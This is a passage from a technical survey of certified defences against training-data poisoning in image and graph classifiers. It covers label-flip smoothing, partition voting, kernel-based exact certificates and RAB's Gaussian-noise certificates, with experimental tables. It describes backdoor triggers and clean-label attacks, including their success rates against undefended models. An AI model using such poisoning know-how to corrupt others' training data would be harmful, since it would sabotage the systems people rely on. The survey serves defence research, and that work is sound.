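With *K* classes, the noise still changes each label with probability *q*, but it now picks one of the other *K* − 1 classes at random. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the divergence becomes

*r*(1 − *Kq*/(*K* − 1)) ln((1 − *q*)(*K* − 1)/*q*),

which is the earlier formula when *K* = 2.

For ten classes and *q* = 0.1, this is 3.906 per flip, more than twice the two-class figure. The noise spreads its changes over nine classes, so it turns a label into the one the attacker chose with probability 1/90. Seeing that label is therefore much stronger evidence of *D*′. Under the tight bound, one flip needs a vote share of 0.9938, the same as two flips need with two classes.

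Raising *q* to 0.5 brings the requirement back down to 0.944, but it also makes half the labels wrong. If the ten classes are equally common, each label then keeps only 22% of its information, compared with 53% for two classes at *q* = 0.1. Protecting against one flip therefore removes more of the training signal with ten classes than with two.

The tight bound also needs more groups. A disputed label can keep its value from *D*, change to its value in *D*′, or change to some third class. The last outcome is equally likely under both sets, so the ratio for a noisy copy depends only on how many disputed labels match *D* minus how many match *D*′. This difference runs from −*r* to *r*, which makes 2*r* + 1 groups, as Bojchevski and colleagues found for discrete data in general, and this number does not grow with *K*.

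Counting the votes is harder too. Treating all the votes for other classes as votes for a single rival is still safe, but it misses some certificates, because A could win with 30% of the votes if no other class had more than 20%.

A better test, like the general condition in RAB, uses the runner-up's share as well. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) gives a version of the generic guarantee that tolerates a divergence of up to

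−ln(1 − (√*p*A − √*p*B)²),

where *p*A and *p*B are the shares of the winner and the runner-up. If the runner-up has all the remaining votes, this equals the two-class tolerance.

Using both vote shares can certify several more flips. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, the two-class formula allows a divergence of only 0.020, while the formula with both shares allows 0.362. With ten classes and *q* = 0.8, each flip adds 0.090, so the two-class formula certifies no flips and the formula with both shares certifies four.

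However, the defender has to estimate these shares from a finite number of votes, and the estimates for all classes must hold at the same time. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, which slightly lowers the winner's proven share. In their graph experiments, the test with both shares certified more predictions at most of the smaller radii, and the simpler test did better at larger ones. On average, the test with both shares certified about one percentage point more.

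## Exact label certificates for linear classifiers

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by choosing a base learner so simple that a short calculation bounds the vote share over all possible noisy labels. The defender fits one model, and the certificate holds with certainty.

### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

The base learner is linear regression on fixed features. A feature map *h* turns each input into *k* numbers, such as the outputs of a late layer of a pretrained network. For *n* training examples, these numbers form an *n* × *k* matrix **X**. The learner treats the labels 0 and 1 as numbers, fits one weight per feature by least squares, and gives a test input the label 1 if its score is at least ½. With two classes, this regression is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier.

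Least squares has an explicit solution. With a regularisation strength λ that keeps the feature weights small, the score of a test input *x* is

*h*(*x*)(**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**y** = **α**ᵀ**y**, where **α** = **X**(**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹*h*(*x*)ᵀ.

α*ᵢ* is the weight of training label *i* in the score of this test input. It depends on the training inputs, the test input and λ, but not on any label if λ is fixed. Flipping label *i* from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the score by exactly α*ᵢ*, and finding the new prediction requires no retraining.

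### Bounding the vote share

The noise flips each label independently with probability *q*, so the score becomes a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound limits how often such a sum strays far from its average. For any *t* > 0, the quantity e^(*t*(½ − **α**ᵀ**y**)) is at least 1 whenever the score is ½ or less, and it is positive otherwise. Its average over the noise is therefore at least the probability of a vote for label 0. Because the flips are independent, this average is a product with one factor per training example:

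P(vote for 0) ≤ e^(*t*/2) × ∏ (*q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−*t*α*ᵢ*)) × ∏ ((1 − *q*) + *q*e^(−*t*α*ᵢ*)).

The first product runs over the examples with label 1 and the second over those with label 0. A negative *t* in the same expression bounds the votes for label 1. The full procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, is short:

1. Compute the matrix **X**(**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹ once.
2. For each test input, multiply it by *h*(*x*)ᵀ to get **α**.
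3. Find the *t* that minimises the bound. The logarithm of the bound is convex in *t*, so Newton's method finds the minimum quickly.
4. Predict label 1 if this *t* is zero or positive, and label 0 otherwise. Convert the bound on the losing share into a number of flips with the closed-form limit.

If the bound stays above one half, the procedure still makes a prediction but certifies zero flips.

Suppose 100 training labels are all 1 and each has weight 0.01. The bound on the losing share is then (2√(*q*(1 − *q*)))¹⁰⁰. At *q* = 0.1 this is 6.5 × 10⁻²³, about a hundred times the true share, and the closed form certifies 14 flips. Using the true share would certify 15, so the Chernoff bound lowers the certificate by only one flip here.

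Sampling is impractical for verifying shares this small. At *q* = 0.0001, the lowest noise level in the experiments, the closed form certifies 23 flips only if the losing share is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. Establishing that by sampling would require about 10¹⁸⁵ unanimous models. A million unanimous models would certify no flips with the closed form and one flip with the tight bound. Even without sampling, Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library, and below *q* = 0.0001 the required precision grew so fast that the optimisation became computationally impractical.

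For more than two classes, the learner fits one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For each other class, the procedure bounds the probability that it outscores the predicted class, then uses the largest of these bounds.

### Results on images and reviews

The quality of the features largely determines how well a linear classifier can do, and Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained them differently for each dataset.

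For handwritten ones and sevens, they trained a small convolutional network on the other eight digits and used 50 features from it. The training set had 13,007 images and the test set 2,163. The smoothed classifier reached 94.5% accuracy without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Its certified accuracy depended strongly on the noise:

| Flipped labels | 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
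|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, *q* = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Certified, *q* = 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| Certified, *q* = 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| Undefended network under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |

The last row comes from attacks, so the undefended network's true robustness is no higher than the row shows. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% in every column.

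Dogfish is a set of 1,800 training and 600 test photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet. The features came from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with all dog and fish images removed. With *q* = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 label flips. An attacker who chose 23 flips separately for each photograph could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. Certified accuracy fell to one half only after about 100 flips, or more than 5% of the training labels.

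For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the paper uses SimCLR, a method that learns features from unlabeled images, and reduces those features to 128 dimensions. Certified accuracy was 50% at 175 label flips and stayed above the 10% expected from guessing up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the labels. The paper gives the noise level for this result as 0.12, but its detailed figures fit 0.012. Results were much weaker on all ten MNIST digits, where certified accuracy was only 57% at a single flip. The features for MNIST were 30 components from a simple statistical decomposition of the pixels.

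The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Each review's features were the average of pretrained vectors for its words, which is a crude summary because most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. At 100 label flips, the best certified accuracy was 54%, barely better than always giving the same answer. Even that number is uncertain, because every certified accuracy in the paper's table for this noise level is a whole multiple of 1/102, which suggests that the figures come from only about a hundred reviews.

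### What the noise adds

On Dogfish, the undefended model was a logistic regression, while the smoothed model was a regularised least-squares fit on features from a different network. The large gap between them could come from the learner, the features or the noise.

One way to separate these is to remove the noise and the vote and calculate the linear classifier's robustness directly. Suppose a test input has a score of 0.80, so the attacker has to lower it by more than 0.30 to change the prediction. Each possible flip lowers the score by a known amount, so the attacker's best strategy is to sort the labels by that amount and flip them from the top. If the largest reductions are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, three flips are enough but two are not, so the exact radius is two flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this greedy strategy is optimal for classifiers of this kind, so finding the radius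 takes only a sort.

The same method also gives the exact radius of Algorithm 1's own prediction. The logarithm of the Chernoff bound is zero at *t* = 0 and convex, so its minimum lies at a positive *t* exactly when its slope at zero is negative. That slope is ½ minus the average noisy score. Algorithm 1 therefore predicts label 1 exactly when

(1 − 2*q*)**α**ᵀ**y** + *q*∑α*ᵢ* ≥ ½.

This is another weighted sum of the original labels with a fixed threshold. If the weights α*ᵢ* add up to 1, the condition reduces to **α**ᵀ**y** ≥ ½, so the smoothed classifier makes the same predictions as the ordinary one. With three or more classes, the two classifiers always agree at realistic noise levels, because the noise shrinks every class's average score by the same factor and adds the same constant.

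For a fixed **α**, sorting gives the exact number of label flips that leave the prediction unchanged. The smoothing certificate is a lower bound on this number and can be far too low. In the example with 100 equal labels, the prediction stays the same after 50 flips, but Algorithm 1 certifies 21 flips at *q* = 0.0001, 14 at *q* = 0.1 and 4 at *q* = 0.4. Replacing the closed form with the tight bound raises the certificate at *q* = 0.0001 from 21 flips to 42.

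With two classes, heavy noise can also change the predictions. Regularisation tends to make the weights add up to slightly less than 1. If they add up to 0.98 and *q* is 0.475, the condition requires an ordinary score of 0.69 for label 1 instead of 0.50. The classifier then leans toward label 0 and becomes harder to attack, partly because its predictions depend less on the labels. This may partly explain why accuracy starts low and hardly falls in the bottom row of certified figures for ones and sevens.

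At the other extreme, *q* = 0.0001 barely smooths the classifier. On Dogfish, 84% of the noisy copies would contain no flipped labels, so the robustness must come mainly from the regularised linear fit. This is consistent with an experiment on ones and sevens, in which the classifier without regularisation reached almost 100% accuracy but certified far fewer flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier by flipping the most influential labels first, which came close to giving the exact answer. On ones and sevens, accuracy under this attack was less than 10 percentage points above certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as *q* fell. They cautioned that another attack might do more damage by loosening the Chernoff bound. The slope argument shows that no other attack can do more damage to the prediction itself, as long as **α** is fixed.

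The Chernoff calculation needs a score that is linear in the labels. The general smoothing argument still covers learners without such a score, such as a deep network trained from scratch on the labels, but the defender has to use sampling for them.

### The regularisation strength

**α** is not quite fixed in the published method, because λ depends on the labels. The paper sets

λ = (1 + *q*) σ̂²*k*κ / 2*n*,

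where κ measures how unevenly the features are spread and σ̂² is the average squared error of an unregularised fit to the received labels. An attacker who flips labels changes σ̂², then λ, and then every α*ᵢ*. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not discuss this gap in the proof.

Flipping a label that the model fits well adds nearly 1 to the total squared error. If σ̂² were 0.05 on a dataset the size of Dogfish, the total would be about 90, and 23 flips could raise λ by roughly a quarter. This increase would rarely reverse a prediction far from the threshold, but the proof does not cover changes in λ.

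Recomputing λ for every noisy copy would restore a fixed function, but the score would no longer be linear in the labels, so the Chernoff bound would not apply. A defender can instead choose λ in advance, estimate it from a few labels that no attacker can change, or compute how much *r* flips could change λ and certify the prediction for every value in that range.

### Partition voting

Smoothing exposes every model in the vote to every flipped label. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited this exposure by giving each label to only one model. Their method against label flipping, SS-DPA, sorts the training inputs without using the labels, distributes them among *k* partitions, and trains one model per partition. The models then vote. Each model may use all the training inputs, but only the labels in its own partition.

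A flipped label can change at most one vote, so at worst it moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If 800 of 1,000 models vote for "cat" and the runner-up has 100 votes, 349 flips cannot change the result. 350 flips could produce a tie, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. The certificate has no sampling error, and the models can be neural networks. Its main limitation is that *k* models can never certify more than *k*/2 flips.

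Adding partitions raises this ceiling but leaves fewer labels for each model. Levine and Feizi report the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
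| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |

With 50 and 250 partitions, the CIFAR-10 result is almost exactly at the upper limit of *k*/2. The vote stays accurate even when individual models are poor, because their mistakes are spread over many classes.

The 392 flips on CIFAR-10 are more than twice the 175 from Algorithm 1, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting versus noise, because the features also differed. Both teams used SimCLR features, but the partition vote was 89% accurate without an attack, while Algorithm 1 certified only 72% of images against one flip. Better features would have helped Algorithm 1 too. The features differed even more on MNIST.

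SS-DPA is closely related to smoothing that randomly hides labels instead of flipping them. Suppose each model is trained with 50 randomly chosen labels out of 60,000, and an attacker flips 200. About 15.4% of the models are then trained on at least one flipped label. With fixed partitions of the same size, the attacker affects at most 16.7% of the models. Fixed partitions are therefore only slightly more exposed, and they remove the need to estimate a vote share. Hiding labels also adds no wrong labels to the training data, as random flipping would.

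An extreme version shows how much the choice of learner matters. To distinguish ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi grouped the unlabeled training images into two clusters and gave each of 13,007 voters a single label. The clustering had already separated most of the ones from the sevens, so each voter used its label only to decide which cluster held the ones. The vote was correct on 95.5% of test images, and all of these predictions were certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Algorithm 1's best result at 2,000 flips was 64%. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot alter the images, since that could change the clusters.

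### Exact certificates for wide networks

Partition voting treats each model as a black box. It uses only the vote count, which doesn't measure how easily a flipped label changes each model, so it has to assume that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. A white-box certificate also uses knowledge of how the model learns.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) introduced LabelCert, a white-box method based on the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another, and it describes training exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, with a suitable loss, the trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between two classes.

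Finding the worst set of label flips means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the attacker picks labels and the learner then fits them. LabelCert replaces the inner problem with the mathematical conditions that any optimal fit must satisfy. This leaves a single mixed-integer linear program, whose solution shows whether any allowed set of flips changes the prediction. The method uses no noise or voting, and its answer is exact for the infinitely wide network. However, solving the program is NP-hard, and the two-class version has three binary variables per labeled example. The experiments therefore used graph datasets with only 10 or 20 labeled examples per class.

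On Citeseer, a network of research papers with 120 labeled papers in six classes, a standard graph network classified 66% of the test papers correctly, but only 10.7% withstood a single label flip and none withstood two. A simplified version without non-linear activations did better, with 35.3% withstanding one flip and 9.3% withstanding two. Because the certificate is exact, every uncertified prediction can be changed by that number of flips.

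In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper, as in all pointwise certificates. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, in which the attacker must use one set of flips against the whole test set. On a two-class citation network with 20 labels, four flips chosen separately for each paper could change any prediction. When the same four flips had to be used for all the test papers, more than 40% of the predictions stayed the same for every network shown.

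Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed the computationally intensive optimisation with their method, ScaLabelCert. A support vector machine normally gives each training example a weight that depends on the labels. A parameter *C* caps these weights, and if *C* is small enough, every weight reaches the cap whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a sum of labels weighted by fixed similarities, and the attacker's best strategy with two classes is again to sort and flip. The same holds for networks trained with a regularised squared error, which correspond to kernel regression.

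A single model without partitions kept some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels), whereas partition voting with 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips.

However, the equivalence behind the claim to certify neural networks is exact only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has width *w*, the known bound on the difference in outputs shrinks like ln *w*/√*w*, but nobody has worked out its constants, so it gives no guarantee for a particular trained network.

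The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments was also very simple, with one hidden layer on top of SimCLR features and no non-linear activation. At infinite width, its kernel is essentially linear, and the squared-error version reduces to regularised linear regression on fixed features, the same base learner as in Algorithm 1. A defender can use that regression directly, so that the certificate needs no assumption about width.

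### Combining partitions with white-box certificates

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also built EnsembleCert, which replaces the one-flip assumption in partition voting. For each model and class, it takes a white-box estimate of the fewest flips that would make the model vote for that class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would overturn the result with the fewest total flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem that can be solved in time proportional to the square of the number of partitions.

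The white-box and black-box certificates differ most when there are few partitions. With 10 partitions, the black-box rule can certify at most five flips, while EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 on CIFAR-10 with strongly regularised kernel regression as the base learner. With 1,000 partitions, its median was 173, and the two certificates were nearly equal. The increase from 173 to 219 is the 26.5% gain mentioned earlier. Using fewer partitions made a larger difference on MNIST, where EnsembleCert certified 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

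Neither result is a record, because Levine and Feizi had already reported 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 485 on MNIST with the same numbers of partitions, using other base learners. Their measure was also stricter, since it counted misclassified images as failures, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues took the median over correctly classified images only. The 26.5% gain is the difference between two ways of using one particular learner.

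Whether partitions help depends on how robust that learner already is. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, a few label flips could change each model's predictions, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. With strong regularisation, the predictions of a model trained on many labels were hard to change, and dividing the labels made each model less robust. On ones and sevens, a single kernel regression still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the point where its best ensemble had none.

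The researchers repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of smoothed linear classifiers, each certified by the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. White-box information again improved the ensemble substantially, but a single smoothed classifier trained on all the labels still did better. The paper prints the two-class formula for converting vote shares into label flips, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If the experiment used that formula, it overstated the certified radii by a factor of about 1.5 at *q* = 0.012 and 2.2 at *q* = 0.1.

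EnsembleCert accepts any valid white-box certificate, so in principle its models could be ordinary finite-width networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with a method that tracks how far flipped labels could move a network's weights during training. They used linear networks, and the heavy computation limited the test to CIFAR-10 and a few partitions. On a single model, the method's certificates were much weaker than ScaLabelCert's. For a deep network that learns its own features from the labels, the black-box vote remains the practical option.

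## Gaussian noise on training inputs: the RAB method

Adding noise to the labels does not protect against an attacker who changes the training images. The fish-and-dog attack by Shafahi and colleagues changed no labels, and a backdoor attacker puts a trigger pattern into some of the images. Weber and colleagues designed RAB to defend against such changes. When Gaussian noise is added to every training image, their general theorem gives a short formula for the certified radius.

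### Training and voting

The defender chooses a noise level σ and a number of models *N*, then proceeds as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image, and leave the labels unchanged.
2. Run the base learner on the noisy images to get one model.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise until there are *N* models.
4. Classify the test image with every model and count the votes.
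5. Compute from the counts a lower bound *p*A on the winner's vote share and an upper bound *p*B on the runner-up's.
6. If *p*A exceeds *p*B, return the winning class and its certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

Most base learners need all these training runs, although for nearest-neighbor classifiers Weber's group found a way to compute the vote shares exactly.

The noise from the first step has to stay fixed while a model trains. Engineers often add noise to images during training, but they usually draw new noise on each pass through the data, which would weaken the certificate. Over 100 passes, the network would receive 100 noisy versions of each image, and their average contains only a tenth of the noise. The certified radius would shrink by the same factor of ten.

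Because the labels get no noise, the certificate compares two training sets with identical labels. If an attacker put stickers on pictures of stop signs and relabeled the pictures "speed limit", the clean set in this comparison lacks the stickers but keeps the false labels.

### The certified radius

Let δ*ᵢ* be the change that the attacker makes to training image *i*, with δ*ᵢ* = 0 for images left alone. The noise is equally strong in every coordinate of the dataset, so the argument that Cohen and colleagues used for one image works for the whole training set treated as one long vector. The length of the total change, in units of the noise, is

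*s* = √(∑‖δ*ᵢ*‖²) / σ.

After the change, the winner's vote share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *s*), and no other class has a share above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *s*). The winner therefore stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *s* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *s*. Rearranging gives the bound in RAB:

√(∑‖δ*ᵢ*‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

With two classes, *p*B is 1 − *p*A and the right-hand side becomes σΦ⁻¹(*p*A), the same radius as for a test image. It does not depend on the number of training images or the number of pixels. The left-hand side, however, now adds up the attacker's changes across the whole dataset.

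If the attacker changes *r* images by the same amount ‖δ‖, the bound becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√*r*))(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

With two classes, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the total radius is about 1.16, as it was for a test image. An attacker can change a single training image by up to that amount without affecting the prediction. If the attacker changes 100 images equally, the limit is 0.116 each, and for 600 images it is 0.047 each. The changes can also be unequal. Changing one image by 1.0 and 30 others by 0.1 each gives a total of √1.3, or 1.14, which is within the radius.

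On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of length 0.047 could alter one pixel of an image by 12 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by less than half a level each. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.0. In this example, the certificate covers that trigger in one training image but not in two.

The limit per image shrinks as 1/√*r* because an observer can pool evidence across the altered images. If the attacker slightly brightens the center pixel in each of *r* images, the noise may hide the change in any one of them. But the average of that pixel over all *r* images has noise of only σ/√*r*, so the brightening becomes easier to detect as *r* grows. All *r* images count because RAB uses every altered image in every training run. In the later framework of Rose and Oprea, RAB is the case with Gaussian noise and no random sampling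 of the training set.

The defender can calculate the total radius without knowing anything about the attack. To turn it into a guarantee against a trigger, the defender must assume upper limits on the trigger's size and on the number of images that contain it. RAB's inference procedure takes both limits as inputs and abstains when the radius is too small to cover them. The limits affect only this comparison, not the trained models or their votes.

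A larger σ increases the radius in proportion, as long as the models still agree. The number of models limits the radius, as it does for test inputs. With α = 0.001, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a total radius of 2.46σ, and one of 200 certifies 1.83σ. At σ = 2.0, which is twice the full range from black to white, 1,000 models could certify against a white one-pixel trigger on a black background in at most 24 training images.

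### Uniform noise

Weber and colleagues also derived the bound for noise drawn uniformly from the interval between *a* and *b*. The noisy copies of the original dataset then fill a box with one side of length *b* − *a* for every pixel of every image. If the attacker changes each pixel *j* of each image *i* by δ*ᵢⱼ*, the box moves, and the fraction of its volume that still overlaps the original box is the product of 1 − |δ*ᵢⱼ*|/(*b* − *a*) over all pixels and images.

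A noisy dataset from the overlap gives no evidence about where it came from, since it is equally likely under both sets. A noisy dataset from outside the overlap reveals its origin with certainty. In the worst case, the winner loses all its votes from the part outside the overlap and the runner-up gains as many. The winner is therefore safe if its lead is more than twice that part, which gives the condition

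1 − (*p*A − *p*B)/2 < ∏*ᵢ*∏*ⱼ* (1 − |δ*ᵢⱼ*|/(*b* − *a*))₊.

The plus sign means that a negative factor counts as zero. If even one pixel changes by more than *b* − *a*, the boxes no longer overlap and no certificate is possible, as in the earlier example of noise between 0 and 1. A certificate also requires the overlap to exceed one half, because a lead can be no larger than 1. Each pixel must therefore change by less than half the width of the noise, even if the vote is unanimous.

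Uniform noise handles triggers that cover many pixels badly. Take noise of width 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.289, and compare it with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, using two classes and *p* = 0.99:

| Pixels changed equally | Uniform noise: limit per pixel | Gaussian noise: limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.067 |

For small changes, the uniform bound depends on the sum of the changes, so spreading a trigger over 100 pixels divides the limit per pixel by almost 100. The Gaussian bound depends on the square root of the sum of their squares, so the same spreading divides the limit by only ten. Uniform noise does better on one-pixel changes when the vote is close. At *p* = 0.75, it certifies changes up to 0.25, compared with 0.19 for Gaussian noise. Weber's team used only Gaussian noise in the experiments because it generally gives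 a larger radius.

### Noise on the test image

RAB also adds noise to the test images, because its models do badly on noise-free ones. For each trained model, it seeds a random number generator with the SHA-256 hash of the model's file and draws one image of Gaussian noise with the same σ as in training. It adds this noise image to every test input before the model classifies it.

The proof still applies because the hashing and the test noise are part of the function *h*. An attacker who alters the training data also alters the hash and the noise, but the worst-case analysis allows for this. The test noise does not enlarge the radius.

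On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, Weber and colleagues measured the effect of adding noise to the test images, with σ = 0.2 and a trigger blended into the whole image. The noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. The trained models were no more robust, but far more of their votes agreed on the correct class.

### Experiments with backdoors

The experiments in the 2020 preprint differ a good deal from those in the 2023 published version. The preprint used three two-class tasks: zeros and ones from MNIST, airplanes and birds from CIFAR, and cats and dogs from ImageNet. The researchers trained 1,000 models for each of the first two tasks and 200 for the third. Their triggers were a single pixel in the middle of the image, a group of four pixels, and a random pattern blended into the whole image. They put a trigger of norm 0.1 into 2% of the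 training images in the weaker setting, and one of norm 1.0 into 10% in the stronger setting.

The noise lowered accuracy only slightly on these easy tasks. Without poison, accuracy at σ = 1.0 was 84.9% on CIFAR and 90.8% on ImageNet, compared with 88.1% and 97.2% for ordinary networks.

The certified radius covers a total change, so it has to be compared with the total size of the attack, which is the trigger's norm multiplied by √*r*. The training sets had 12,665, 10,000 and 20,000 images, which gives the following totals for the one-pixel trigger:

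| Task | Altered images | Norm of trigger | Total change | Attack success on ordinary network | Certified accuracy at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 253 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 96% | 96% at radius 2.0 |
| MNIST | about 1,267 | 1.0 | 36 | 99.9% | 87% at radius 2.0 |
| CIFAR | 200 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 12% | 73% at radius 0.5 |
| CIFAR | 1,000 | 1.0 | 32 | 94% | 63% at radius 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 400 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1% | 74% at radius 0.5 |
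| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1.0 | 45 | 94% | 61% at radius 0.5 |

The reported radius exceeds the total change only in the first row. That result is a success, because the attack fooled an ordinary network almost every time, yet 96% of the test images had a correct prediction that the triggers provably could not have altered. In the three rows with strong triggers, the total change is more than ten times the largest radius that could be certified with the numbers of models used. The certified accuracies in those rows are valid for the stated radii, but they do not cover the attacks tested.

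The weak attack on CIFAR has a total change of 1.4, which 1,000 models could in principle cover at σ = 1.0, but the published figures stop at 0.5. On ImageNet, even a unanimous vote of 200 models falls short of the 2.0 required. These weak attacks mostly failed against ordinary networks on both datasets.

The smoothed classifier often resisted attacks far stronger than its certificates covered. The strong one-pixel trigger on CIFAR fooled an ordinary network 94% of the time, but the preprint reports that the smoothed classifier was 74% accurate on backdoored data at σ = 1.0. The noise evidently makes the trigger harder to learn, though the proof does not account for this effect.

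The preprint describes turning votes into bounds with Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than the Clopper–Pearson interval. With 1,000 models and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's lower bound on the vote share is at most 0.941, which limits the radius to 1.57σ. But the preprint reports many certified MNIST predictions at 2σ, so the calculation probably used a tighter interval. Clopper–Pearson would allow those radii.

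The published version reports much lower figures. Weber and colleagues again trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, with triggers of norm 0.1. Certified accuracy was about 23–24% on MNIST, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette.

One reason for the drop is that the researchers scored accuracy only on test images where the attack had succeeded against an ordinary network. An ordinary network therefore scores zero by construction, and the certified figures measure the share of those failures that the defence provably corrects. They cannot be compared directly with certified accuracies over a whole test set, such as the 80% on ImageNette in the comparison of test noise, which also included small radii. The defence's result on ImageNette is close to trivial, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be immune to any poison and score around 10%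 on ten equally common classes.

The researchers also trained the models in an unusual way, fine-tuning each one from a pretrained network on only 0.1% or 1% of the training data. For MNIST, that is 60 or 600 images, which also limits how many poisoned images a model could have trained on. If every fine-tuning image had a trigger of norm 0.1, the total change would be 0.77 for 60 images and 2.45 for 600. A certificate that covers the larger change requires a σ of about 1.0 when all 1,000 models agree.

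Fine-tuning on a small set makes 1,000 training runs feasible and limits the attacker's total perturbation, but the certificate then doesn't cover most of the learning, which happens during pretraining. The proof treats the pretrained network as part of the fixed rule, which is correct only if the attacker had no influence on the pretraining data. A defender who collects both the pretraining and the fine-tuning images from the same untrusted source gets no guarantee from RAB.

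On the same hard inputs, the smoothed classifier was right about 40% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and more than 30% on ImageNette, counting predictions with and without a certificate. Three methods that try to detect and remove poisoned images before training had comparable results. Those methods give no proof, so an attacker who knows them may find a way around them.

Weber's team tried to make the votes more consistent by training each model with DP-SGD, as well as adding noise to the images. They expected that limiting the influence of individual examples would widen the gap between *p*A and *p*B. They found no significant gain in certified accuracy, and in many settings the preprint's figures were worse with DP-SGD. On CIFAR, with the weak one-pixel trigger and σ = 0.5, private training raised the share of predictions certified at radius 0.5 from 73% to 80%, but more of those predictions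 were wrong, and certified accuracy fell from 69% to 67%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 76% to 43%. The certified radius in this experiment came only from the noise on the images, not from the noise in DP-SGD.

### Denoising the training images

The main drawback of noisy training images is that models learn less from them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add Gaussian noise to the whole training set, remove most of it with a ready-made diffusion model, train a classifier on the cleaned images, and repeat the process to collect votes. A diffusion model is a network that reconstructs images from noisy versions at a series of noise levels, and the method picks the level that matches σ.

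The cleaning comes after the noise, so it is part of the function being smoothed and the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(*p*). As with RAB's pretrained networks, the diffusion model must be trained on data the attacker could not alter.

Clean-label attacks fit this certificate better than most backdoors do. The attacker doesn't change the labels, so the noise on the images covers everything the attacker changes.

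Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, which took about 1.7 days on one A100 GPU. Their accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest. The paper measures the distance between two datasets by adding up the norms of the changes to all the images. The Gaussian formula allows the root of the summed squares instead, which is never larger than the plain sum. For 100 images changed by 0.1 each, the sum is 10 and the root is 1. The certificates are therefore valid under the paper's definition, but they cover larger changes than it suggests.

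They then tested the defence on seven published clean-label attacks, three of which were backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter up to 500 of the 50,000 training images. The table gives the success rate of four attacks by an attacker who knew the victim's network, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
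| Poison Frogs, fine-tuned model | 99% (93.6%) | 0% (93.3%) | 1% (91.8%) | 0% (84.8%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuned model | 100% (93.5%) | 4% (93.3%) | 0% (92.6%) | 0% (87.5%) |
| Witches' Brew, trained from scratch | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) | 11% (46.7%) |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor, trained from scratch | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) | 13% (46.8%) |

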